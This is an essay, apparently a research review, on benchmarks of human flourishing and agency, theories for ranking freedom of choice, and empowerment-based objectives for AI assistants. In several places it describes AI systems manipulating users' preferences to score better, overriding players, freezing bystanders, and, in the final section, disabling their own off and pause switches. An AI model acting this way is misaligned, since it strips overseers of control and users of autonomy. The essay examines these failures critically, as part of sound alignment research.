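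Neither document tells an assistant how to treat a particular user, which is what the AI companies' standards are for. Anthropic judges a user's reliance by whether she would endorse it on reflection, which is close to judging by v instead of u. OpenAI's rule against deciding for the user fits London and Heidari's view that one should tell someone a fact before overruling her. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI sets a minimum level of mobility or companionship, so the model has to judge how strongly to recommend R.

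### Benchmarks of flourishing and agency

Other researchers test existing models. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which has seven dimensions. Six are VanderWeele's domains of flourishing, and the seventh is faith and spirituality. VanderWeele regards religious community as a pathway to flourishing rather than one of its principal components. The developers, led by the technology company Gloo, added faith partly because of research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture.

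Models answer factual questions and give advice on everyday problems. Other models grade the advice, including its bearing on other dimensions. For instance, advice about savings gets a relationships score if it mentions talking to family. The benchmark combines the factual, advice and cross-dimension scores by a geometric mean, then combines the seven dimensions in the same way:

Score = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s₇)^(1/7)

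The geometric mean gives weak areas more influence than an ordinary average would. For scores of 90 and 10, the average is 50 but the geometric mean is 30. OpenAI's o3 came first among 28 models with 72, although it scored only 43 for faith and would have scored 78 overall without it. The benchmark's developers set a target of 90, which they call somewhat arbitrary.

Over three-quarters of the questions are factual, and many come from exams. A model can raise its health score by knowing anatomy, which is weak evidence about whether the people it advises are healthy.

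Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, then graded models on both the general rubric and a Christian one, using the same questions and scoring method. Twenty models tested in December 2025 averaged 78 on the general rubric and 61 on the Christian one. The developers had cut the questions from 1,229 to 807, so these scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. The rankings also differed, with two versions of Grok tied for first on the general rubric and Qwen3 first on the Christian one. Advice to forgive a friend for the sake of one's own healing scored well on the general rubric but lost marks on the Christian one, whose criteria included scripture and reconciliation.

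Laukkonen and colleagues would avoid choosing one theory of wellbeing, because virtue, achievement and happiness often support one another. But when a grader has to judge advice about forgiveness, the verdict depends on which theory the grader uses.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson et al., 2025) defines agency as a person's capacity to willfully shape her future by acting in her environment. It tests AI models on six behaviours drawn from theories of agency, using 500 simulated requests for each. A grading model starts each response at 10 points and deducts points for faults, such as 7 points for giving a student the answer when she had asked only for guidance. The score for each behaviour is the average over its 500 requests.

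| Behaviour | Average for 25 models |
|---|---|
| Avoiding value manipulation | 42.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | 39.6% |
| Leaving important decisions to the user | 39.2% |
| Encouraging learning | 33.5% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | 33.0% |
| Asking clarifying questions | 24.2% |

The newest models in the test were GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, so these scores are for an earlier generation of models. Sturgeon and colleagues also had 468 people rate some of the answers. The grading model's agreement with the average human rating was 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.32 for a typical individual rater.

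The tests for value manipulation use odd values, such as caring more about palindromes than money, and a model loses points if it steers the user back towards the money. An assistant that kept pressing Asha to accept R would therefore do badly, and it would also lose points if it made the decision for her at her request. The Flourishing AI Benchmark, however, gives the lowest possible score to an answer that is useless because it defers, so a cautious reply might do well on one test and badly on the other. Sturgeon and colleagues tell developers not to use their scores as optimisation targets.

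*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), published in October 2026, is the broadest of these benchmarks. It turns criteria from 26 benchmarks, including the Flourishing AI Benchmark, into 809 pass-or-fail metrics. 460 of them check for helpful behaviour, such as encouraging friendships, and 349 check for harmful behaviour, such as encouraging excessive use. One model plays a teenager or an adult in a six-turn conversation designed to make the tested model fail, and another model judges the result.

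Across 48,540 conversations, the ten tested models showed the helpful behaviour 68.7% of the time but avoided the harmful behaviour only 53.1% of the time. Because the simulated user is meant to provoke failures, these figures don't measure how often models do harm in ordinary conversations. The judge's verdict matched the majority view of human experts in 83.3% of the cases the experts reviewed.

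### Who decides what counts

| Proposal | Who chooses the dimensions | Who weights them | Evidence used |
|---|---|---|---|
| London and Heidari | Nussbaum for the minimums, each person for her goals | Nobody | Philosophical argument and examples |
| Ratti and Graves | Nussbaum, with auditors picking the relevant capabilities | Nobody | Developers' records and social research |
| Company standards | The company | Mostly the model, case by case | What the model learns about the user |
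| Hilliard and colleagues | VanderWeele and the developers | The developers, who treat the seven dimensions equally | Factual answers and AI-graded advice |
| Sturgeon and colleagues | The researchers | The researchers, through the deductions | AI-graded replies to simulated users |
| Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | Existing benchmarks and outside contributors | The developers, through how they combine the metrics | AI-judged simulated conversations |

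Combining pass rates can hide a choice of weights. If a benchmark had 200 metrics for mental health and 50 for physical safety, and counted every metric equally, mental health would have four times the influence of physical safety. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues check how much their model comparisons change under other weightings. Their open submission process lets clinicians, teachers and affected communities propose metrics if they supply evidence. This process is closer to Sen's idea of public reasoning than a fixed list is, although contributors may disagree about when affirmation becomes flattery.

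Only London and Heidari's model gives each user her own list of goals, and it doesn't explain how an AI would discover those goals. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) tries to avoid needing such a list by valuing people's ability to reach a wide range of possible goals.

### Measuring what users can do afterwards

The benchmarks grade a model's answers, so they can't show whether a real person became more capable. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes tracking whether repeated help leaves users more, less or equally able to act on their own. Possible warning signs include fewer attempts to do things alone, distress when the AI is unavailable, and handing over decisions that the user could reasonably make herself.

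These measures need a baseline. Asha is 78 and may lose strength whatever her assistant does. If her mobility under R fell from 7 to 6 over several years, while that of similar people without help fell from 7 to 4, the plan would probably have worked.

Fewer attempts can also mislead, since Asha might stop cooking under D simply because she enjoys having someone else do it. To check, she could agree to switch the assistant off for one week every few months. If she cooked proper meals that week, she would still have the capability even though she rarely used it. If she went hungry, she would have lost it because of either D or age, and comparing her with similar people who had no assistant would help show which.

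## Measuring the freedom in a set of options

Switching the assistant off for a week would show whether Asha can still cook, but not how much freedom her options give her. If she can decline help, offering plan D gives her the set {D, K}, and offering plan R gives her {R, K}. Each set contains a plan the other lacks, so a designer who wants an AI to expand people's freedom needs a way to compare the two sets.

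Economists usually judge an option set by the best option in it. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, points out that under standard theory, a shopper would be exactly as well off as before if everything except her favourite bundle of goods became unavailable. Asha's favourite is K, so by this standard {K}, {D, K} and {R, K} are equally good, and an assistant that never mentions R does as well as one that offers it.

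Sen objects that even if losing R did Asha no harm, she might still be less free than before. How much freedom she has differs from how much that freedom adds to her wellbeing.

### The counting theorem

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, tried to answer the question about the amount of freedom without using anyone's preferences. Below, ~ means "offers as much freedom as" and ≻ means "offers more freedom than". They proposed three axioms:

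- No choice: {x} ~ {y}. All sets with a single option offer the same freedom, because none of them offers a choice.
- Some choice: {x, y} ≻ {x}. Two options offer more freedom than one.
- Independence: if x is in neither A nor B, adding x to both doesn't change how they compare.

Each axiom seems reasonable, but the only transitive ranking that satisfies all three is one that counts the options. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, give a full proof. With four options, a, b, c and d, it works like this:

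1. {a} ~ {c}, because neither offers a choice. Adding b to both gives {a, b} ~ {b, c}.
2. {b} ~ {d} for the same reason. Adding c to both gives {b, c} ~ {c, d}.
3. So {a, b} ~ {c, d}. By swapping one option at a time, we can show that any two sets of the same size tie.
4. {a, b} ≻ {a}. Adding c to both gives {a, b, c} ≻ {a, c}. All pairs tie, so any three options beat any two, and the same step works for larger sets.

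The axioms don't require a complete ranking, but they produce one.

Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, shows that ranking sets by counting their options follows mainly from the first axiom. The other axioms can be weakened to require only that two options offer at least as much freedom as one, and that adding the same option to two sets can't reverse their order. The remaining rankings still count options, although they may ignore any beyond some limit, such as five.

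### Terrible options and near-duplicates

Pattanaik and Xu themselves called the counting rule naive. Sen attacked the first axiom with an example, quoted by Barberà and colleagues, in which he wants to walk home from the office. In one case he may only hop home on one leg, and in the other he may only walk. The axiom implies that he is equally free in both cases, which he considers absurd. Foster develops another example from Sen's work, in which the counting rule ranks a set of three terrible options equal to a set of three excellent ones.

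An AI objective has to specify what the system should bring about, so its designer must account for the value of freedom as well as its amount. Counting options could be defended as a measure of the amount, but the value would then need a separate measure.

Counting options doesn't help with Asha's plans either. {D, K} and {R, K} contain two options each, so they tie. Suppose the assistant offers six more versions of D that differ only in which soup comes on which day. The set with D then wins by eight options to two, although Asha still can't get to the shops. An assistant rewarded for the number of options would probably add soups, because that is much easier than helping a 78-year-old regain her strength.

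The faulty axiom here is independence. Adding a version of D to {R, K} gives Asha a new way to live, but adding it to {D, K} only lets her have a different soup on Tuesdays. In *Freedom of choice*, Klemisch-Ahlert (1993) quotes Pattanaik and Xu's admission that their framework contains no information about how similar the options are.

*Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets* nevertheless defends keeping a counting component, arguing that a ranking should be neutral between people's values. This is a serious reason to be wary of weights, since a designer who decides that soups don't matter is deciding on Asha's behalf. But counting the soups requires a similar decision, because we first have to say whether seven versions of D are seven options or one, and that depends on which differences we think matter.

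An option set also leaves out why an option is missing. Barberà and colleagues compare someone who can't become a footballer because of a physical disability with someone whom the state bars from playing because he is black. The same career is missing from both sets, but we might think the second person has lost more freedom. Similarly, a measure based only on Asha's options would give the same result whether she couldn't go out because of a bad hip or because her assistant had locked the door.

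### Diversity, reasonable preferences and the best option

The table applies four measures to Asha's possible sets. The diversity scores use weights invented for the example.

| Measure | {K} | {D, K} | {K and seven versions of D} | {R, K} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of options | 1 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Diversity | 3 | 5.1 | 5.7 | 7 |
| Options that some reasonable person might choose | 1 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
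| Best option by Asha's ranking | K | K | K | K |

The diversity measure follows the approach of the economists Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe in *A Theory of Diversity* (2002), who give weights to attributes instead of options. If λⱼ is the weight of attribute j, the diversity of a set A is:

v(A) = the sum of λⱼ over every attribute j that at least one option in A has

An attribute counts once, however many options share it. In the table, the weights are 3 for running her own day, 2 for having meals cooked for her, 4 for getting out of the house, and 0.1 for each particular choice of soups. The six extra versions of D therefore add only 0.6.

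This solves the problem of the soups, but someone has to choose the attributes and weights. If getting out had a weight of 2 instead of 4, {R, K} would score 5 and fall just behind {D, K}. An option can also add diversity without being good. A plan under which Asha slept in the garden would raise the score because it would have attributes that no other plan had, unless the designer gave those attributes no weight.

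Klemisch-Ahlert uses geometry to measure how similar options are. If we plot each option as a point, an extra option adds freedom only if it lies outside the range of the existing ones, which is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all. Scored on nourishment, mobility and company, K is (6, 3, 3) and D is (9, 3, 3). A version of D with slightly plainer food, at (8, 3, 3), lies on the line between them and adds nothing, while R, at (7, 7, 6), lies well outside and adds freedom. Unfortunately, a miserable life at (1, 1, 1) also lies well outside, so the measure counts it as adding freedom too.

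Another way to account for the quality of options is to ask what a reasonable person might want. According to Barberà and colleagues, the political theorist Peter Jones and Robert Sugden called an option significant if some reasonable person in the agent's position would prefer it to everything else in the set. Jones and Sugden proposed that adding a significant option increases freedom, while adding an insignificant one leaves it unchanged.

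These two principles are inconsistent with the axiom that all single-option sets are equal. Suppose every reasonable person would rather walk home than hop:

1. {walk, hop} ≻ {hop}, because walking is significant.
2. {hop} ~ {walk}, because neither offers a choice.
3. {walk} ~ {walk, hop}, because hopping is insignificant.

By transitivity, {walk, hop} offers more freedom than itself. Sen would drop the second step.

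Pattanaik and Xu later suggested counting only the options that some reasonable person might choose from the set. This removes hopping when walking is available, but it doesn't change the count of soups if reasonable people have different favourites. It also still treats three terrible options as equal to three excellent ones if people disagree about which of the terrible options is least bad. Another of their rules handles that case by first discarding any option that every reasonable person would think worse than something in the other set, so the excellent set scores three and the terrible set scores zero. This rule doesn't change the count of soups either.

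All these rules depend on whose preferences we call reasonable. Sen thinks the person's own preferences are the relevant ones, while Jones and Sugden allow a person's own ranking to be unreasonable. If a designer decided that no reasonable person would rank K first, K would add nothing to a set that contained R, even though it is Asha's favourite plan.

Foster compares sets by the person's possible preferences instead of counting options. One set offers at least as much freedom as another if, under every preference the person might turn out to have, its best option is at least as good as the other's best option. If only one preference is possible, this is the economists' usual rule. If every preference is possible, a set offers at least as much freedom as another only if it contains all the other's options. For Asha, {D, K} and {R, K} remain unranked as long as she might come to like D best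 of the three plans but might also come to like R best.

Judging sets by their best option avoids the problems with the soups and the terrible options, but it gives no value to anything Asha won't choose. Foster describes three rules by Walter Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu that also count the options: compare the best options and break ties by number, compare the numbers and break ties by the best option, or require one set to do at least as well on both. All three favour the seven versions of D over R, because K is the best option in both sets and the set with more soups is larger.

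### Kreps's theorem

David Kreps's 1979 theorem explains why someone might value options she doesn't currently want. She may be choosing today what will be available later, without knowing what she will want then. Ahn and Sarver (2013) give the example of someone who wants to keep both salad and steak available because she isn't sure which she will prefer at dinner.

Kreps starts with a complete and transitive ranking of the sets we can form from finitely many options. He assumes two further things:

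- Adding options never makes a set worse.
- If adding the options in B to a set A makes no difference, it still makes no difference after we enlarge A with other options.

Any ranking that satisfies these axioms fits a formula of this kind:

V(A) = the sum, over possible future tastes s, of the highest U(x, s) for any option x in A

Here U(x, s) is the value of option x under taste s, multiplied by the probability of that taste. For each taste, the person picks her favourite option from the set, and V is the sum of the resulting U values.

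Suppose there is a 70% chance that Asha will keep wanting to stay at home and a 30% chance that she will start wanting to go out.

| Future taste | Chance | Value of K | Value of D | Value of R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying at home | 70% | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Going out | 30% | 3 | 4 | 9 |

The values of the sets are:

- V({K}) = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 3 = 7.9
- V({D, K}) = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2
- V({R, K}) = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 = 9.7
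- V({D, R, K}) = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 = 9.7

Offering R is worth much more than offering D, even though R is Asha's last choice today. R is valuable because it does well in the case where K does badly. Extra soups add very little. If the best of them raised the value of D from 4 to 4.2 under the going-out taste, V({D, K}) would rise from 8.2 to 8.26.

The example also shows why independence fails. D adds 0.3 to {K} but nothing to {R, K}, because under either taste Asha would prefer R or K to D. Kreps's second axiom implies that D adds nothing to any larger set containing R and K.

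His first axiom doesn't suit everybody. Asha would violate it if she asked her assistant to disconnect scam calls.

### Whether options matter only because tastes are uncertain

Kreps's theorem establishes only that his formula fits the ranking. The formula also fits some rankings that have nothing to do with uncertainty, so the theorem doesn't show that freedom is valuable only because we don't know what we will want. Suppose there is one future taste for each option, under which that option is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. Adding up the best values across all the tastes then gives the number of options in the set. Kreps's formula therefore fits Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule, which they designed to ignore preferences altogether.

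We can also write the diversity measure as a sum over tastes, if we treat each attribute as a taste for that attribute alone. Nehring's *Preference for Flexibility and Freedom of Choice in a Savage Framework* interprets the same theorem both ways, as a result about uncertain tastes and as one about the attributes that make freedom effective. We can also describe such a ranking in terms of tastes without using a sum. Gorno and Natenzon's *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility* shows that whenever extra options never make a set worse, we can describe the person as extremely pessimistic about her future tastes.

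We can't infer how likely each taste is from a ranking of sets alone. A 30% chance of a taste that values R at 9 contributes the same 2.7 as a 15% chance of one that values it at 18. Ahn and Sarver show that if we also know what the person later chooses, we can separate a taste's probability from the values it assigns, and check whether she predicted her choices correctly. Suppose Asha insisted on keeping R available and then chose K every month for years. She might have misjudged her future tastes, or she might have wanted R available for some other reason.

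Sen (1999) argues in *Development as Freedom* that choosing can be valuable in itself. Fasting differs from starving, for example, because a person who fasts could choose to eat. If Asha knew for certain that she would always prefer K, R would add nothing to Kreps's sum. Sen could still say that she was better placed with {R, K} than with {K} alone, because she would be choosing to live at home.

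Economists who champion freedom have long disagreed about why it matters. Sen contrasts Milton Friedman, who mainly defended economic freedom for its results, with James Buchanan, who gave priority to liberties and democratic rights on other grounds. Barberà and colleagues describe an argument from Mill that choosing develops people's faculties, and one from the philosopher Robert Nozick that people give their lives meaning by shaping them according to their own plans. Mill's argument still treats choice as a means, but to a person's development rather than to satisfying whatever she turns out to want.

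If choice is valuable because it exercises our judgement, an extra option can make a choice less valuable. Sugden points out that someone may have to think hard to choose among three evenly matched options, but no longer needs to once an obviously better fourth is added. A ranking based on this value would violate Kreps's first axiom, so his formula couldn't reproduce it with any set of future tastes.

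In *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, Gustafsson argues against valuing freedom of choice for its own sake. He sets out five conditions that should hold if it has such value. One is that a set offers some freedom of choice whenever rational people could disagree about which option is best. The conditions can't all be true, so anyone who defends the intrinsic value of freedom of choice has to reject at least one, much as Sen rejects the claim that all single-option sets offer equal freedom.

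An assistant rarely needs to settle this dispute before offering R, because nobody can be certain what Asha will want next year. The greater danger is that the assistant can influence what she is likely to want. If it made sure she would still want to stay at home, {K} alone would be worth 10, more than the 9.7 it could achieve by offering R and leaving her tastes alone. Giving extra points for a real choice would reward the assistant for keeping R available, but it would still score higher by making sure she never wanted to take R.

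## AI systems trained to increase people's options

Rewarding an AI for people's empowerment, meaning how much their actions can influence which future states come about, has two attractions. An assistant rewarded this way has no reason to change what Asha wants, because its score doesn't depend on what she wants. It also doesn't need to know her goals, which are hard to learn and may change. It can work out what her actions would lead to from a model of her surroundings.

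### Empowerment as channel capacity

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005. They borrowed it from communication theory, where the capacity of a channel, such as a telephone line, is the most information a sender can get through it. Here the person's action A is the message, her surroundings are the channel, and the later state S is what comes out at the other end. The information that passes through is:

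I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is our uncertainty about the later state, in bits, before we know what she does. H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know. Empowerment is the largest value of I(A; S) that any way of choosing among her actions could produce:

E = the maximum of I(A; S) over all probabilities p(a) of taking each action

Suppose Asha acts once, each action has a certain result, and k different results are possible. Knowing her action then removes all uncertainty, so H(S | A) is zero and E is the largest possible value of H(S). We are most uncertain when all k results are equally likely, which gives:

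E = log₂ k

If Asha can choose between K and seven versions of plan D, she has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. If she can choose between K and R, she has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. In this simple world, empowerment ranks option sets exactly as Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule does, so both rank extra soups above trips to the shops.

The two measures differ when results are uncertain. If the assistant mixed up K and R one time in ten, Asha would still have two options, but her empowerment would fall from 1 bit to 0.53.

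The measure assigns probabilities p(a) to the eight plans, but nobody expects Asha to pick among them at random. Salge, Glackin and Polani explain in *Empowerment* (2013) that the measure concerns only how a person could affect the world. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) likewise uses the maximising probabilities to score a state, not to predict behaviour. An option Asha never takes counts as much as one she takes every day, which fits Sen's view that losing an option she would have turned down can still make her less free.

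Designers can avoid the problem with the soups by choosing which parts of the future count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) does this with a "sensor" that selects some components of the later state. If the sensor records only whether Asha is at home or out, the eight plans give her 0 bits and {R, K} gives her 1. If it records only what she has for dinner, the eight plans again score higher. So choosing a sensor involves the same judgement as weighting attributes in a measure of diversity.

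### Tests with a landing game and a kitchen

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) tested the idea first on a simulated person trying to reach a goal on a grid with heavy blocks in her way. One assistant moved the blocks to raise her empowerment, which the researchers estimated by counting the distinct states that random movements led to. Another tried to infer her goal from her actions.

When the person started at the centre with blocks on all four sides, the goal-inferring assistant always succeeded if it had only two candidate goals and one was right. Its success rate fell to 55% if the true goal wasn't among the candidates, and to 50% if it considered every square a possible goal. It failed when it put a block on top of the true goal, because the person then waited beside the block and gave it no further clues. The empowerment assistant succeeded every time, but the person needed 4.8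 steps on average, compared with 2.6 when goal inference worked well.

Du and colleagues then had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a game about using thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could override the player's controls but couldn't see the flags. One version was trained with a bonus for empowerment, which the researchers approximated by how widely the lander's final positions varied over ten random flights. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with this version and 17% with one trained without the bonus. They also rated their control over the lander higher, at 4.7 out of 7 against 3.6, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions.

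When the bonus was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, probably because a lander can go almost anywhere from the air but not from the ground. The same conflict arises whenever someone wants to settle on one thing. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a family that has far fewer choices of holiday after having a child. An assistant that maximised the family's options would have a reason to discourage them from having the child.

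Myers and colleagues use a variant called effective empowerment. It replaces the best possible p(a) with the probabilities of the actions the person actually takes, which are easier to estimate from her behaviour. They tested it in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a program that imitated human players. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the person's reward | Du and colleagues' method | Acting at random |
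|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Effective empowerment outperformed random actions by roughly 20% to 40%. This is the most important comparison because the other two methods did little or no better than random actions. In Coordination Ring, the assistant followed its partner's lead even though it had no model of what its partner wanted. It waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full.

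Myers and colleagues also prove a connection between effective empowerment, ℰ, and the average reward J that a person gets by her own standards. If the assistant looks far enough ahead:

√ℰ ≤ (β/e) × J

Here β measures how reliably the person acts on her goals, and e is about 2.72. High empowerment therefore guarantees at least a certain average reward. But J is an average over all the rewards the person might have, and the proof assumes that these are spread evenly over every state of the world. For Asha, that would mean assuming she is as likely to want to spend an afternoon in the broom cupboard as at her daughter's. The argument that the algorithm helps people therefore relies on an assumption about their goals, even though the algorithm never infers them.

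Using people's actual behaviour also creates a problem, because an assistant could raise its score by making people less settled in their preferences. It could not do this under Klyubin's original measure. Suppose R is available to Asha but she chooses K every day. Because her choice is completely predictable, her effective empowerment is 0 bits, just as it would be if R were unavailable. It would be 0.47 bits if she chose R on one day in ten, and 1 bit if she chose it on half of all days.

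### Writing code up to the next decision

Programmers who use AI assistants often accept a long block of code and then have to fix the part where the assistant guessed wrong. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) observe that someone typing predictable text has little influence on how the program turns out. They trained language models to write that text and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make.

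They built the training data in three steps:

1. Take a finished program and cut it off at a random point.
2. Have a language model estimate the probability p of each possible length of the text that followed.
3. Train the assistant to write the longest stretch for which −log₂ p is below a threshold η.

With η at 0.32, the assistant learns to write only text to which the model assigns a probability of at least 80%. Nobody has to rate the results, because the training uses only existing programs.

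In one simulation, Google's Gemma 3 27B played the programmer on 554 competition problems. It solved 17.6% with help from a small Llama model trained this way, compared with 7.0% with the best alternative form of assistance. Eighteen human programmers then tried two assistants for 15 minutes each, without knowing which was which. The baseline was the same Llama model without the training, limited to about 20 word fragments per suggestion. For this study, Ellis and colleagues loosened the threshold to 4, which allows text with a probability as low as 1 in 16.

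| | Trained to empower | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 14 | 4 |
| Suggestions per participant | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* suggests, in its conference version, that people like an assistant that does the easy parts and leaves them the interesting work. That is plausible, though people may just have liked shorter and less frequent interruptions. Although the method was designed to work without human approval, the researchers judged it mostly by whether people approved of it. The human study measured what participants liked and kept, not whether they solved more of the problem.

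Ellis and colleagues hope to extend the method to agents that do things for a person when she would predictably do them herself. Reordering her usual groceries would probably help Asha. But she also predictably stays at home, so an agent might decline an invitation for her because she had declined the last twenty. A habit she formed because going out was difficult is as easy to predict as one she chose freely, so the agent could automate her adaptive preferences.

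### Harm to people the assistant doesn't serve

Each of these assistants helps one person. If Asha's assistant booked the only wheelchair taxi every morning in case she needed it, she would have more options and her forty neighbours would have fewer.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied this problem on 400 randomly generated grids, each containing a user, a bystander, an assistant and some boxes. They trained one assistant to raise the user's effective empowerment and another to infer and serve the user's goal. They counted the bystander as disempowered if she had less effective empowerment than she would have with an assistant that acted at random.

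| What the assistant could do | Bystander disempowered: raising the user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered: inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differed significantly only in the last two rows. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant froze bystanders because it treated their movements as interference. The empowerment assistant had less reason to freeze them because it calculated the user's empowerment assuming that the bystander would move at random.

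The assistant trained on empowerment still did a lot of harm. In one layout, it pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, a box trapped the bystander in a corner, and the assistant left it there because the user never needed to go to that corner. The second case is a failure to help, and it counts as disempowerment only because an assistant moving boxes at random would sometimes have freed the bystander.

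Yang and colleagues then trained an assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tried it on 106 layouts in which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but users achieved significantly less. The sum also weights the two people equally, and the researchers say there is no basis for deciding whom to prioritise.

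### Heitzig and Potham's measure of power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed an objective that covers everyone affected and measures whether people can attain goals, not just whether they can influence events. They revised it in August 2026 in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, which cites Sen's capability approach as its inspiration and builds the objective in stages.

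A goal g is a set of states in which the goal counts as attained. A person's capability to attain it, C, is 1 if she has already done so. Otherwise it is:

C now = γ × the expected value of C at the next step

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so C is the probability of attaining the goal, reduced for delay. If Asha had an 80% chance of reaching the shops in exactly two steps and no chance after that, and γ were 0.99, C would be 0.99² × 0.8 = 0.78.

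The next stage combines her capabilities for all possible goals into her individual power:

I = log₂ (the sum of C^ζ over all possible goals)

Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from axioms. The main ones are:

- Neutrality: her power depends on how attainable her possible goals are, not on which goals they are. Together with some technical conditions, this means that we add up the same function of C for every goal.
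- Reliability: being sure of one goal and having no chance of another is better than having an even chance of each. The function must therefore curve upwards.
- Delay: if everything takes equally longer, no comparison changes. This makes the function a power of C, with ζ greater than 1.
- Additivity: her power in two unrelated parts of life adds up. If she has three choices in one and four in the other, she has twelve combinations, and log₂ 12 = log₂ 3 + log₂ 4. This requires the logarithm.

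They suggest setting ζ at 2. Someone who can choose between two certain results has log₂ (1² + 1²) = 1 bit. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, each with two different results, can get any one of the four results with probability 0.5, and has log₂ (4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits. A person who can attain any of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits, the same value that channel capacity gives.

To combine different people's power, they use a formula that favours those who have least:

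P = −log₂ (the sum of 2^(−ξI) over all people)

With ξ at 1, powers of 3 bits and 1 bit give 2⁻³ + 2⁻¹ = 0.625, so P is 0.68. Powers of 2 bits each give 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so P is 1. Both total 4 bits, but the equal distribution scores higher. A larger ξ protects the weakest more strongly. If ξ were 3 and eight people had 1 bit each, no gain for seven of them could make up for reducing the eighth person's power to zero.

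An assistant with this objective couldn't ignore Yang's bystanders. But every additional person adds a positive term to the sum, which lowers P. One person with 2 bits gives a P of 2, and two such people give a P of 1. This does no harm while the population is fixed, but an AI that could influence how many people were born would score higher if fewer were. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that applying the measure on a very large scale would raise questions of population ethics.

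Finally, the AI scores actions by P over the whole future, giving extra weight to periods when people have little power and penalising uncertainty. It tends to choose actions with better scores, but not always the highest-scoring one, because Heitzig and Potham expect the measure to miss some important aspects of power.

### Menus, confirmations and off switches

Heitzig and Potham worked out how an AI with this objective would behave in several simple situations. In one, the AI decides how many options to offer a person who sometimes picks the wrong one. If β measures how reliably she picks the option she wants, her chance of getting it from a menu of k options is e^β / (e^β + k − 1), and the best size for the menu is about:

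k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

With β and ζ both at 2, that is about six.

| Options | Chance of getting the one she wants | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 |
| 8 | 51% | 1.08 |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 |

This measure improves on channel capacity, which would favour the longest menu possible, because it limits how many soups the assistant offers. But it doesn't solve the problem of the soups, because it gives the assistant no reason to prefer R. K and seven versions of D would still give Asha 1.08 bits, while K and R would give her only 0.63.

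The result on confirmation is more encouraging. Suppose Asha gives the wrong instruction 10% of the time, and the assistant can ask her to confirm before it acts. With γ at 0.99, her capability to get what she wants is 0.891 if the assistant obeys immediately, 0.964 if it asks once and 0.958 if it asks twice, so it should ask once. If she told it to cancel her daughter's visit, it would check with her and cancel the visit if she confirmed, because she could never achieve that goal if it always refused.

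The AI would also make binding promises about how it will respond to instructions, since people can plan better when they know what it will do. It would tend to follow social norms that help people reach their goals.

A bigger worry is that the AI may disable its off switches. In the model, people have more power while the AI is helping them. A pause interrupts that help, but destroying the AI ends it permanently, so under most settings the AI disables the button that would destroy it and leaves the pause button working. In an example where people have 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without it, the AI also disables the pause button if the chance that someone will pause it at any given step is above roughly 1 in 11.

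Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase human power according to the measure. That is not very reassuring, since the AI would be relying on its own estimate of how useful it is, and people most need an off switch when that estimate is wrong. One modification the paper suggests is to make the AI assume that it may become corrupted and start to reduce people's power, which would presumably give it a stronger reason to leave the switch alone.

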